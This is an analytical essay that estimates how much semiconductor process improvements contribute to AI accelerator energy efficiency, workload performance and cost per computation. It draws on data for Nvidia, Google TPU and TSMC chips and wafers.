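Rubin's result depends heavily on its power setting. Nvidia reportedly raised the chip's power rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts and increased its clock speeds to compete with AMD (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*). Chu and colleagues describe the two figures as default settings for the same chip. The higher setting increases a whole rack's power draw by 20% but performance by much less. Nvidia publishes only one peak speed, so dividing it by 1,800 watts gives an upper limit on efficiency.

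Nvidia also quotes figures for an entire data center, which are harder to compare. By its specifications, 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt site provide 160 million trillion FP16 operations per second, or 1.6 trillion per joule. That allows only 2,500 watts per chip in total. A chip drawing 2,300 watts would leave 200 for its share of the processors, network and cooling, so the chips probably have to run below their full power rating. Nvidia nevertheless calculates the total with every chip at peak speed.

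For comparison, xAI's Colossus, which uses Nvidia's older H100 and H200 chips, reaches about 0.67 trillion operations per joule by Pilz and colleagues' figures. Rubin may therefore improve a whole site's efficiency more than its chip rating suggests, although the two figures are based on different assumptions about power.

### From Hopper to Blackwell

Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 and Blackwell-generation B200 both use processes in the N5 family, so most of the efficiency improvement between them has to come from something other than the process.

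A GPU's peak speed is its number of multiprocessors times the number of operations each performs per clock cycle times the clock speed. Multiprocessors are blocks with their own matrix units and control circuits. The table uses the slightly faster, roughly 1,200-watt version of B200 found in Nvidia's GB200 system because Chu and colleagues use it as their baseline for Rubin.

| | A100 | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
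|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dies per package | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiprocessors | 108 | 132 | 160 | 224 |
| FP16 operations per multiprocessor per cycle | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Peak clock (GHz) | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.90 | 2.38 |

From H100 to GB200, peak speed rose by 1.21 × 2.00 × 1.04 ≈ 2.5 times. Power rose by 1.7 times, which leaves an efficiency gain of 1.47. For the standard B200, the gain is 1.56. Four changes could have contributed to the improvement:

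- **More silicon:** A second die can double speed, but it also doubles power if both dies run like the old one. It improves efficiency only if the designer uses the extra circuits to run everything at a lower voltage.
- **Lower clocks:** The peak clock did not fall. But rated power per die dropped from 700 watts in H100 to 500 in B200, and a chip that reaches its power limit slows down. B200 may therefore run further below its peak clock under a heavy load, in which case its rated efficiency is too flattering.
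- **Larger matrix units:** Each multiprocessor does twice as many operations per cycle. One instruction and one delivery of data can then serve more multiplications, which saves energy on each.
- **Number formats:** These contribute nothing to the FP16 comparison. They matter when each chip uses its narrowest floating-point format, which is FP8 for H100 and FP4 for GB200. Efficiency then rises from 2.9 to 8.3 trillion operations per joule, a gain of 2.9 times. Half the bits per number account for a factor of 2, and the other changes account for the remaining 1.47.

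Published specifications can't divide that 1.47 any further. Larger matrix units are the most likely main cause, and Rubin provides some support for this.

Rubin is made on a new process, but Nvidia doubled the width of its matrix units only for FP8 and FP4. Compared with GB200 at 1,200 watts, Rubin at 2,300 watts does 17% fewer FP16 operations per joule but 1.8 times as many FP4 operations. Both results come from the same chip, so the process can't explain the difference between them.

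FP16 efficiency fell partly because the power rating also has to cover the wider FP4 circuits and memory that is 2.75 times as fast. Nvidia also used much of the process gain to raise the clock speed. The method used earlier for A14, applied to TSMC's claims for N3E, implies that a 25% faster clock takes about 16% more power per circuit. Operations per joule then rise by only 8%, compared with 52% from TSMC's equal-speed claim.

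These steps also allow a rough estimate of the gain from the process alone. H100 had both a new process and matrix units twice as wide, and its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.81. Blackwell doubled the width again without a new process, and its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.47 to 1.56. Dividing H100's gain by Blackwell's leaves about 1.2 for the process. The same calculation for Rubin in FP4 also gives about 1.2. TSMC's equal-power claims for the H100 and Rubin processes, 1.15 and 1.18, are much closer to these estimates than its equal-speed claims of 1.43 and 1.52. The estimates assume that doubling the width improves efficiency by the same factor each time, which can't be confirmed from three generations.

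A new process doesn't guarantee that a chip improves in every format. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* points out that Rubin is slower than Hopper in standard FP64, the 64-bit format common in scientific computing. Nvidia used the new transistors for other formats. Rubin's power rating is also more than three times that of Hopper's H100, so its rated FP64 efficiency is less than a third as high.

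### Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's gains

Dally published the best-known estimate of where Nvidia's improvement came from. In 2023, he calculated that the peak speed of a single chip had risen a thousandfold in ten years, from about 4 trillion FP32 operations per second on the K20X to 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second on the H100. A later version, in his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture (2026), covers twelve years and ends with Blackwell.

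| Source of gain | To H100 | To Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | About 13× (implied) |
| Process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 2× |
| Second die | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

In logarithms, the process accounts for 13% of the total in both versions. Number formats account for about 40%.

Narrower formats save so much energy because a multiplication circuit has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits leaves about a quarter of the work. Dally lists 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an FP32 multiplication on a 45-nanometre process and 1.1 for FP16. Addition benefits less, and the energy needed to move a number is roughly proportional to its length in bits. The saving is useful only if the AI model still works well with less precise numbers.

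"Complex instructions" are commands that do many operations at once. On the same 45-nanometre scale, fetching and decoding one instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules. A simple instruction that multiplies two FP16 numbers and adds a third uses only 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic, so with this overhead its two operations take about 16 picojoules each. The matrix instruction that Nvidia introduced in 2017 does 128 operations with 110 picojoules of arithmetic, or about 1.1 picojoules per operation including the overhead. That is about 14 times less energy per operation, without any change of process.

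Dally's breakdown is a chip designer's own accounting, and Nvidia has an interest in stressing design's contribution. Some of the factors are also generous. Chu and colleagues report that programmers basically ignored the form of sparsity behind the factor of 2, because forcing half the values to zero made models less accurate. Without that factor, the gain to H100 falls to 500 times, and the process share rises to 15%. Dally's explanation of the format gain also doesn't match the figure of 32, because the three steps he describes in the lecture, 4, 4 and "almost 4," multiply to nearly 64.

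A larger problem is that the breakdown measures speed per chip, while the process factor measures performance per watt. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) reports totals for both from an earlier talk by Dally. Between 2012 and 2024, speed per chip rose by a factor of 5,000 and hardware efficiency by a factor of 1,250, which implies that power per chip rose about fourfold. A threefold gain from the process makes up 15% of the efficiency total on a log scale.

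Dally's process factor looks plausible. The factor of 2.5 for H100 covers the whole move from 28 nanometres to the N5 family. TSMC's claims for power at equal speed multiply to 3.2 from N16 to N5 alone, and its speed claims multiply to 1.5. A factor of 2.5 over the longer period therefore suggests that Nvidia gained less than the equal-speed claims implied. The later factor of 3, spread over twelve years, is about 10% a year, between the 6% and 15% that TSMC's claims give from N7 to A14.

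Some of the design gains can't be repeated. At the 2024 workshop that the National Academies describe, Dally called number formats and complex instructions largely "mined out." Instruction overhead is now only about 11% of the energy spent on arithmetic, so eliminating it would improve efficiency by at most a factor of 1.11. Formats have already gone from 32 bits to 4. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Rubin can store a model's weights in about 3 bits each but still does the multiplication in FP8. Dally expected future gains to come mainly from sparsity and thought smaller transistors were unlikely to contribute much.

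### The process share of annual growth

Growth accounting offers a way to estimate the process's share without relying on Nvidia. Yearly gains multiply, so the calculation uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

process share = ln(1 + process growth) ÷ ln(1 + total growth)

TSMC's ten-year totals from N7 to A14 give process growth of 6.2% a year at equal power and 15.4% at equal speed. With total growth of 40%:

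- **Equal power:** ln(1.062) ÷ ln(1.40) = 0.060 ÷ 0.336 ≈ 18%.
- **Equal speed:** ln(1.154) ÷ ln(1.40) = 0.143 ÷ 0.336 ≈ 43%.

Everything other than the process then has to supply growth of 32% a year in the first case (1.40 ÷ 1.062) and 21% in the second (1.40 ÷ 1.154). The shares depend on which efficiency trend the forecaster is trying to explain:

| Efficiency trend | Total growth per year | Process share, equal power | Process share, Dally's factor of 3 | Process share, equal speed |
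|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chips, tensor FP16 | 40% | 18% | 27% | 43% |
| AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 34% | 21% | 31% | 49% |
| Machine-learning accelerators, FP32 | 26% | 26% | 40% | 62% |

The process accounts for the largest share of the efficiency gain in FP32, where narrower formats contribute nothing and matrix units very little. Its share would be smallest if the forecaster let the number format change. From A100 in FP16 to Rubin in FP4, rated efficiency rose almost 20-fold in about six years, or roughly 60% a year, and the process accounts for only 13 to 30% of that growth.

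The equal-power column is probably the better guide for accelerators, since Nvidia has raised both clock speeds and power. But TSMC's totals run from 2018 to a process due in 2028, while the FP32 trend starts in 2010. Earlier processes such as N7 improved faster, so the table may understate how much the process contributed in the past.

### Density and larger matrix units

The accounting also assumes that designers could have made the same improvements on an old process. Often they couldn't, because larger matrix units need more transistors, and an old process fits fewer of them in the same area.

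At A100's density, H100's transistors would have needed a die of about 1,200 mm², above the lithography limit of 858 mm². Rubin's 336 billion transistors would have filled more than three full-size dies at B200's density. Some of the gain attributed to design in the accounting was therefore possible only because the process became denser.

Suppose a new process multiplies efficiency by 1.2 and a larger matrix unit multiplies it by 1.5, for a total of 1.8, but the larger unit fits only on the new process. In logarithms, the process accounts for 31% of the gain and the design for 69%. But without the new process, the chip would have had neither improvement, so removing the process would eliminate the whole gain, while removing only the larger unit would eliminate 69% of it. Shares measured this way add up to 169%, so they can't be used to divide the credit between process and design.

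Blackwell weakens this objection. Nvidia doubled the width of its matrix units without a denser process by putting two large dies in one package, so density was helpful but not essential, at least for that step. But a second die costs money, so an old process would have limited operations per dollar more than operations per joule.

Gains from narrower number formats depend less on transistor density, because the same circuits can do more operations. An FP4 multiplier is much smaller than an FP16 one, so a designer can add FP4 support to a chip made on an old process and still improve efficiency. The objection therefore applies mainly to matrix units and the number of multiprocessors. Given this objection, 18 to 43% is a reasonable estimate of the process's direct contribution to efficiency, but it underestimates how much progress would have been lost if processes had stopped improving.

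## How much of a process gain reaches an AI workload

Peak operations per joule describe an accelerator whose arithmetic circuits are always busy. In real use, these circuits often wait for data, and then faster logic saves little time. Pass-through is the share of a process gain that appears in the performance of a real workload. When a language model generates an answer, pass-through can be close to zero for speed but roughly half to two thirds for energy, because logic that draws less power saves energy even when the chip is waiting for memory.

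### Compute, bandwidth and latency

Running a model involves a long series of operations, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. In a compute-heavy operation, the arithmetic takes the most time. In a bandwidth-heavy one, the most time is spent moving numbers from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips beside the processor. A latency-heavy operation is too small or irregular to keep the arithmetic circuits or the memory busy, so fixed delays take up most of its time.

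The number of calculations an operation does for each byte it loads separates the first two groups. The version of Nvidia's H100 tested in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) can do 835 trillion 16-bit calculations and load 3.9 trillion bytes per second, so an operation that does fewer than 214 calculations per byte leaves the chip waiting for memory.

Language models work in two phases that usually fall on opposite sides of this threshold. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each weight it loads (one of the model's learned numbers) for many tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip needs the weights again for each one. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill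 as often compute-bound and decode as memory-bound.

A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token, which is one calculation per byte. Servers raise this ratio by processing requests from a batch of users together, but it would take a batch of about 214 to reach the H100's threshold.

Batching does not help with attention, the step in which the model reads the earlier text, because each user's text is different. *AMMA* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates that attention in a typical recent model does 32 calculations per byte in FP8. Nvidia's Rubin could do 795 in the time it takes to load one byte, so attention uses only 4% of the chip's peak speed.

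### The "Defying Moore" model

*Defying Moore*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, provides a formula for the effect of a new process on a mix of such operations:

speedup = 1 ÷ (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

- **r_bw, r_c and r_l** are the shares of running time that the old chip spends on bandwidth-heavy, compute-heavy and latency-heavy operations. They add up to 1.
- **s_bw, s_c and s_l** are the factors by which each group speeds up on the new chip.

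The article's main example moves a chip from 12 to 3 nanometres without changing its architecture or its area of about 800 mm². Memory bandwidth stays the same, so s_bw is 1. The new chip has room for 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits, each 2.165 times as fast, which makes s_c 14.5. For latency-heavy operations, the article assumes that speed grows more slowly than the number of circuits. If it grows with the square root of that number, which is one of the options the article considers, s_l is 2.6.

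If the old chip spends 64% of its time on compute-heavy operations, 26% on bandwidth-heavy ones and 10% on latency-heavy ones, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 1 ÷ (0.260 + 0.044 + 0.039) ≈ 2.9

Arithmetic is 14.5 times as fast on the new chip, but the model runs only 2.9 times as fast because the chip spends three quarters of its time on operations that are limited by memory. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the speedup only to 3.3 times.

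According to the article, a language model gains at most a factor of 2.9 from the move from 12 to 3 nanometres. The same method gives a factor of 2.0 for the move from 12 to 7 nanometres, which implies a factor of 1.45 for the move from 7 to 3. For the wider set of AI tasks in the MLPerf benchmarks, moving to 3 nanometres gives a factor of 2.1 from 12 nanometres and 1.3 from 7.

### Validation on V100 and A100

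To check the formula, the article compares its predictions with measured speedups from Nvidia's 12-nanometre V100 to its 7-nanometre A100.

| Model | Task | Measured speedup | Predicted speedup | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Image classification | 1.7× | 2.0× | 18% |
| SSD-ResNet34 | Object detection | 1.8× | 2.1× | 17% |
| BERT | Language | 2.1× | 2.3× | 10% |
| DLRM | Recommendation | 1.2× | 1.8× | 50% |
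| RNN-T | Speech recognition | 2.2× | 2.4× | 9% |
| UNET | Medical imaging | 2.1× | 2.1× | 0% |

The formula never underestimates the speedup. It is least accurate for DLRM, which spends 65% of its time on V100 in latency-heavy operations, although the validation treats that share as zero for every model. The formula also overestimated the speedup in separate tests on small matrix multiplications, which are latency-heavy too. It predicted 1.6, and the measured values were 1.2 to 1.4.

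This validation uses A100's actual speed and bandwidth, so it tests the formula but not the forecast to 3 nanometres, which calculates arithmetic speed from the process and keeps bandwidth fixed. For BERT on V100, the forecasting method gives a speedup of 2.1 at 7 nanometres, which matches the measured value only because two errors cancel. The method assumes that arithmetic became 3.4 times as fast and memory no faster, but arithmetic actually became about 2.6 times as fast and memory about 1.7 times as fast.

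### The model's assumptions

The formula needs time shares from the old chip, but the 64% share for compute comes from a hypothetical 3-nanometre successor to H100. Using BERT's measured shares on V100 instead (72% compute, 25% bandwidth and 3% latency) raises the speedup only slightly, from 2.9 to 3.2.

The effect on the move from 7 to 3 nanometres is much larger. On A100, BERT still spends 73% of its time on compute-heavy operations, because A100 also has faster memory than V100. Applying the article's own scaling values to the time shares measured on A100 gives a speedup of about 2.6, so 1.45 is not an upper limit for language models.

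Keeping memory bandwidth fixed is reasonable for isolating the effect of the process, since designers can also connect faster memory to a chip made on an old process. It is much too pessimistic for forecasting real products, because newer products also have more memory bandwidth. Multiplying the number of memory stacks by the maximum bandwidth per stack, both listed by Ma and Patterson, gives 1.2 trillion bytes per second for V100, 4.1 trillion for H100 and 16.4 trillion for Rubin. Actual products differ somewhat from these values.

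The table repeats the 12-to-3-nanometre example with faster memory.

| Growth in memory bandwidth | Speedup from memory alone | Speedup from memory and process | Factor added by the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0× | 2.9× | 2.9× |
| 2× | 1.1× | 4.7× | 4.1× |
| 3.3× (V100 to H100) | 1.2× | 6.2× | 5.1× |
| 13.3× (V100 to Rubin) | 1.3× | 9.8× | 7.4× |

Faster memory alone helps the old chip little, because that chip spends most of its time on arithmetic. But it more than doubles the gain from the new process. A forecaster therefore can't choose a pass-through rate for the process without also forecasting memory speed. Memory bandwidth has grown quickly, but more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose by a factor of 80 and their memory bandwidth by a factor of 17.

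The article's process values are also doubtful. It cites scaling equations by Stillmaker and Baas that cover processes from 180 to 7 nanometres, so the values for 5 and 3 nanometres lie outside their range. The equations had trouble even inside it. Sarangi and Baas (2021), in *DeepScaleTool*, compared them with TSMC's figures for the step from 10 to 7 nanometres:

| Reduction from 10 to 7 nm | TSMC | Stillmaker and Baas |
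|---|---|---|
| Area | 30–35% | 59% |
| Delay | 10% | 19% |
| Power | 35% | 9% |

*Defying Moore* gives the same power value at 5 and 3 nanometres, so its chip saves no power in that step, whereas TSMC claims a 34% reduction for N3E. The article's speed gain from 7 to 5 nanometres is 45%, three times the 15% TSMC claims for N5. Its area values nearly match TSMC's claims for logic.

These errors hardly affect the speedup of 2.9, because memory accounts for so much of the remaining time. Using TSMC's claims instead of the article's speed values lowers it only to 2.8. The errors matter more for efficiency. By the article's values, each circuit at 3 nanometres draws 43% of its old power, so 6.7 times as many circuits would draw at least 2.9 times as much power when all of them are busy. The speedup of 2.9 is therefore a gain per chip and can't be used to estimate the gain per joule.

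*Defying Moore* also argues that better design can replace a new process. Its evidence is Galileo, a 12-nanometre accelerator that beats Nvidia's A100 by a factor of 2.5 and H100 by 1.4 in inference (running a trained model). But Galileo exists only in simulation, while the Nvidia results come from real chips. A simulation can easily miss delays, software problems and power losses that appear in a finished product.

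### Google's TPU v3 and TPU v4

Google's own accelerators provide better evidence on energy. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, measured two successive TPUs on Google's production workloads.

| | TPU v3 | TPU v4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 16 nm | 7 nm | – |
| Clock (MHz) | 940 | 1,050 | 1.12 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 123 | 275 | 2.2 |
| Memory bandwidth (billion bytes per second) | 900 | 1,200 | 1.3 |
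| Mean power in production, with memory | 220 W | 170 W | 0.77 |
| Measured performance | – | – | 2.1 |
| Measured performance per watt | – | – | 2.7 |

Performance rose almost as much as peak speed, although memory bandwidth rose by only a third. TPU v4 has 128 megabytes of extra on-chip memory, which reduces how often the chip accesses HBM. Switching this memory on made the workloads about 1.2 times as fast on average and one of them twice as fast. The new process probably helped make room for it, since TPU v4 has more than twice as many transistors on a smaller die. Higher density can therefore speed up a workload that is limited by memory access and wouldn't benefit from faster arithmetic.

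Jouppi and colleagues attribute about 40% of the 2.7-fold gain in performance per watt to the technology and the rest to design, but they do not say how they divided it. The process contributes a factor of 1.5 if the 40% is a share of the gain's logarithm, or 1.7 if it is a share of the 170% increase.

At a 12% faster clock, the expected efficiency gain from TSMC's claims for N7 over N16 is about 1.8 times, using the same method as for A14. On a log scale, 70 to 90% of that gain reached Google's workloads. This share is high, but it comes from one pair of chips and depends on Google's own estimate of how much the new process contributed. The comparison also leaves out Google's large language models because they were poorly suited to TPU v3.

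### MLPerf Power

*MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,841 energy measurements from 60 systems, ranging from tiny sensors to data-center servers. Submitters measure a whole system's power while it runs a standard task, so the results include memory and processors.

Energy efficiency on two language models, GPT-J and Llama 2, rose more than 100-fold in about a year, which is far too much to come from a new process. Efficiency on older tasks such as BERT and ResNet improved little in recent rounds.

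Software explains part of the difference. When companies resubmitted identical hardware in the next round, efficiency rose in 89% of cases, and by more than half in 18%. One unchanged system became 1.48 times as efficient at ResNet over four rounds, which is more than the 1.37 times that TSMC's equal-speed claim implies for the step from N2 to A14.

Tschand and colleagues also followed one company's accelerator through successive hardware versions with the software held constant. On BERT, performance rose to 1.72 times its original level while power fell to 0.38 times its original level, which they round to a fourfold efficiency gain. MLPerf did not verify these results. The new versions had better circuit designs and faster links between chips, so the case shows that hardware gains can reach a workload, but not how much of the gain came from the process.

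### Energy for moving data

A foundry's logic claim does not cover the energy used inside HBM, which memory companies make with their own processes. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) gives 3.44 picojoules per bit read from HBM3e, a recent generation, so loading one 16-bit weight takes about 55 picojoules. The paper also reports a measurement of about 1 picojoule per 16-bit operation on an H100 whose arithmetic circuits were busy, so the multiplication and addition that use the weight take about 2 picojoules.

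Suppose a new process reduces the arithmetic energy by 27%, TSMC's figure for A14 at equal speed. With one user, the total energy falls from 57 picojoules to 56.5, a saving of 1%. With a batch of 100, the chip loads the weight once and spends 200 picojoules on arithmetic, so the total falls from 255 to 201, a saving of 21%. The example leaves out the energy of moving data within the processor, which can be large.

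Yu and colleagues measured an H100 drawing 693 watts, almost its full rated power, while attention on a long text used only 5% of its arithmetic capacity.

| Use of power in H100 | Watts |
|---|---|
| HBM | Under 200 |
| Static power, which the chip draws even without work | 125 |
| On-chip networks, cache and control circuits | About 370 |

The last two rows cover energy used on the logic chip, which a new process can reduce, though perhaps by less than it reduces arithmetic energy. From 45 to 7 nanometres, the energy per operation improved by a factor of 2.6 on average, but the energy of on-chip memory access improved by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4, according to Google figures reported by Cadence. *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (kevins981, 2021), which covers the same research, reports that wires improved by a factor of less than 2. Access to external memory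 improved by a factor of 6.3, mainly because of better packaging.

Adiletta and colleagues found much lower power in decode, only 34% of the H100's rating, compared with 90% in prefill. This is compatible with the result from Yu and colleagues, who ran a single operation that kept the memory over 90% busy. Adiletta and colleagues ran a whole language model on four chips and reached only 32% of the memory's peak bandwidth, because starting each operation and exchanging results between chips took up much of the time. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate that faster memory will be wasted unless such exchanges take only about a millionth of a second.

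### Measured energy per token

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of two accelerator generations. It covers 46 models and compares Nvidia's H100 and B200 at equal response times. The two chips are made on nearly the same process.

| Task | Comparisons in which B200 used less energy | Median saving with B200 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 63 of 72 | 35% | 53% more to 82% less |
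| Image generation | 18 of 21 | 15% | 4% more to 23% less |
| Video generation | 11 of 14 | 4% | 6% more to 8% less |

B200's rated FP16 gain of 1.56 times corresponds to 36% less energy per operation. The median reduction for language models is almost the same, but this is partly a coincidence, because B200 also has more memory and can therefore serve larger batches or fit a model on fewer chips. Image and video models, which depend more on arithmetic, gained much less, partly because some were too small to use B200 fully.

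Batch size alone changed the energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. One Qwen model used 0.15 joules per token in ordinary conversation and 0.31 when reasoning through hard problems, because longer answers filled the memory and forced smaller batches. A forecaster who compares energy per token on an old and a new chip without matching the batch size and type of task could easily mistake a change in use for a gain from the new process.

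Better memory can reduce energy use within a single chip generation. The H200 has about 1.4 times the memory bandwidth of the H100, and more capacity. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) found that the H200 used 16 to 39% less energy per token than the H100 on models that use all their weights for every token. That saving is about as large as the 25–30% that TSMC claims for a full process generation, though the two test systems may have differed in more than memory.

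*The 1/W Law* (2026) projects 2.1 times as many tokens per joule on H200 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The measured savings correspond to 1.2 to 1.6 times as many, though for different models and batch sizes.

### A pass-through estimate for A14

No accelerator on A14 exists yet, but memory's share of energy can be used to make a rough estimate of how much A14's customers could gain. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026), which models a future accelerator, puts memory at up to 6% of power in prefill and 33% in decode. Adiletta and colleagues put HBM at 30 to 50% of energy when batches are small. The estimates below assume that A14 reduces all energy on the logic chip by 27% and does not affect memory.

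| Work | Memory's share of energy | Gain in work per joule | Pass-through (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic alone | 0% | 1.37× | 100% |
| Prefill | 6% | 1.34× | 93% |
| Decode, low memory share | 30% | 1.23× | 67% |
| Decode, high memory share | 50% | 1.16× | 46% |

The equal-speed claim is a sensible choice for decode because a faster clock would mostly add waiting time. For prefill, it overstates the gain if designers also raise the clock. The decode estimates are somewhat too high if wires and on-chip memory improve less than TSMC's test circuit.

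A14's claimed gains of 1.2 times in density and 1.16 times in clock speed would together let a chip of the same size do 1.39 times as much arithmetic per second, at about 1.2 times the power. If memory stayed the same, the article's language-model mix would run 1.23 times as fast, and decode limited only by memory would not speed up.

Both sets of estimates cover only the accelerator. GPUs typically account for just over 60% of a server's energy use in language-model inference, according to *TokenPowerBench* (2025). If the server's other parts use as much energy as before, decode savings of 14 to 19% on the accelerator amount to about 8 to 11% for the whole server.

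## From a better process to cheaper computation

Price-performance is the number of operations per second for each dollar of a chip's purchase price. A broader version counts operations per dollar over the chip's life, including the cost of electricity. The three standard foundry claims are not enough to estimate either, because they leave out the price of a wafer, the silicon disc that a foundry makes many chips on. Even the wafer price helps little with accelerators, because manufacturing the logic chip accounts for a small part of what the buyer pays. The logic chip in Nvidia's H200 costs roughly $350 to $600 to manufacture, while the H200 sells for about $26,000.

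### From a wafer to a finished accelerator

The manufacturing cost of a logic chip depends on how many working chips come from each wafer:

cost of a working chip = wafer price ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

Yield is the share of chips that work. The H200 uses the same 814 mm² logic chip as the H100, and about 60 of these fit on a 300 mm wafer. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the group's estimates of AI chip components, puts the cost of a 5 nm wafer at about $17,500 and typical yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85%. The wafer cost per working chip is then $17,500 ÷ (60 × 0.85) = $343 at the highest yield and $583 at the lowest.

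Yield can cancel a density gain. If 80% of chips work on the old process and only 60% on the new one, each working chip costs a third more at the same wafer price. Early yield reports are hard to apply to accelerators. TSMC reported an average yield above 80% for a 256-megabit memory array on N2, which Jones considers an excellent result for that stage of development. But at N2's memory density, that array covers only about 7 mm², less than a hundredth of the area of the H200's logic chip.

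The designer then adds memory, packaging and other components, and the seller adds a margin. The buyer also pays for electricity. A new process affects each of these costs differently, so we start with the one most directly related to the foundry's claims.

### Cost per transistor

If yield stays the same, the cost per transistor is multiplied by the wafer price ratio divided by the density ratio. In *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, Patel and Ahmad (2022) reported that an N3E wafer costs about 35% more than an N5 wafer. With the 56% density gain that TSMC obtained on its test core, each transistor costs 1.35 ÷ 1.56 = 0.87 times as much as on N5. A dollar therefore buys about 15% more transistors, which they called the weakest improvement for a major process in more than 50 years.

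Most designs do worse. With the 30% density gain expected for a typical chip, each transistor costs 4% more. Designers can avoid some of this increase by moving only the computing circuits to the new process and leaving memory and analog circuits on separate chips made on an older process.

The 35% comes from industry rumours, but TSMC's spending in Arizona supports it. The first plant there, for N5, cost $12 to $13 billion for 20,000 wafers a month. TSMC then raised the total to $40 billion for 50,000 wafers a month, with the extra 30,000 on N3. The investment per wafer of monthly capacity is therefore 38 to 55% higher for N3 than for N5.

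Epoch AI estimates a smaller price difference, with medians of $17,500 for 5-nanometre wafers and $20,000 for 3-nanometre wafers in 2024 and 2025. With that 14% increase, a typical design's transistors would be 12% cheaper on N3E. Epoch's range for 3-nanometre wafers is $17,000 to $22,000, and elsewhere Epoch uses a median of about $19,000. Public estimates are too imprecise to show whether the typical customer's transistors became cheaper or more expensive.

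For N2, a widely repeated rumour put the wafer price at $30,000. Jones estimates that 3-nanometre wafers sold for less than $20,000. If the rumour is right, the price would rise by more than half while transistors would be packed 1.15 times as densely, so each transistor would cost at least 30% more.

Jones expected a lower price for three reasons. Before 3-nanometre production began, customers had insisted that those wafers would cost $20,000 to $25,000, but TSMC's later financial results implied a price thousands of dollars below $20,000. High-volume customers also pay much less than low-volume ones, so a rumoured price may be real but not typical. Finally, a price of $30,000 would push customers towards Intel and Samsung.

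The last reason has weakened since Jones gave it in early 2025. TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity is booked through 2028, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), so TSMC has little reason to offer discounts.

TSMC doesn't publish wafer prices, so the $30,000 figure remains a rumour. A SemiWiki post relays media reports that TSMC would raise prices on its most advanced processes by 5 to 10% from 2026. That would raise the price of a $20,000 3-nanometre wafer to between $21,000 and $22,000. N2's transistors would then cost the same as N3E's if an N2 wafer cost roughly $24,000 to $25,000, and more if the wafer cost more than that.

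Cost per transistor also does not account for speed. To estimate the gain in computation per dollar, a forecaster should multiply the density gain by the speed gain, then divide by the increase in wafer price. The table does this using TSMC's claimed speed gains of 18% for N3E and 15% for N2.

| Step | Wafer price | Density gain | Cost per transistor | Operations per second per wafer dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
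| N5 to N3E, TSMC's test core | 1.35× | 1.56× | 13% lower | 1.36× |
| N5 to N3E, typical design | 1.35× | 1.30× | 4% higher | 1.14× |
| N5 to N3E, typical design, Epoch's prices | 1.14× | 1.30× | 12% lower | 1.34× |
| N3E to N2, rumoured price | 1.50× | 1.15× | 30% higher | 0.88× |
| N3E to N2, price rising with density | 1.15× | 1.15× | Unchanged | 1.15× |

A typical design on N3E can therefore deliver more computation per dollar spent on wafers, even if its transistors cost slightly more. The figures in the last column are somewhat optimistic because TSMC's density and speed claims may overlap. They also assume that each circuit draws as much power as before, so a chip with more circuits needs more power.

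### Estimates over several generations

The best-known estimates of transistor cost over a longer period disagree. *Defying Moore* lists relative values for wafer price, area and transistor cost. Khan and Mann's CSET model gives foundry prices for a chip with the same number of transistors at each process. Each row in the table starts at 1.00 for the oldest process.

| Estimate of relative transistor cost | 16/12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
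|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defying Moore*, listed cost | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| *Defying Moore*, wafer price × area | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Khan and Mann | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.72 | – |

The first two rows should match if yields stay the same, but the rows differ. Lower yields could explain why the listed cost is higher at 5 and 3 nanometres, but not why it is lower at 7. The move from 5 to 3 nanometres saved only 4% per transistor by the listed costs, whereas multiplying price by area gives a saving of 21%.

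In Khan and Mann's figures, costs stop falling at 7 nanometres mainly because wafer prices rise much faster than in *Defying Moore*. Their 5-nanometre wafer costs 4.3 times as much as their 16/12-nanometre one, while the ratio in *Defying Moore* is 2.1.

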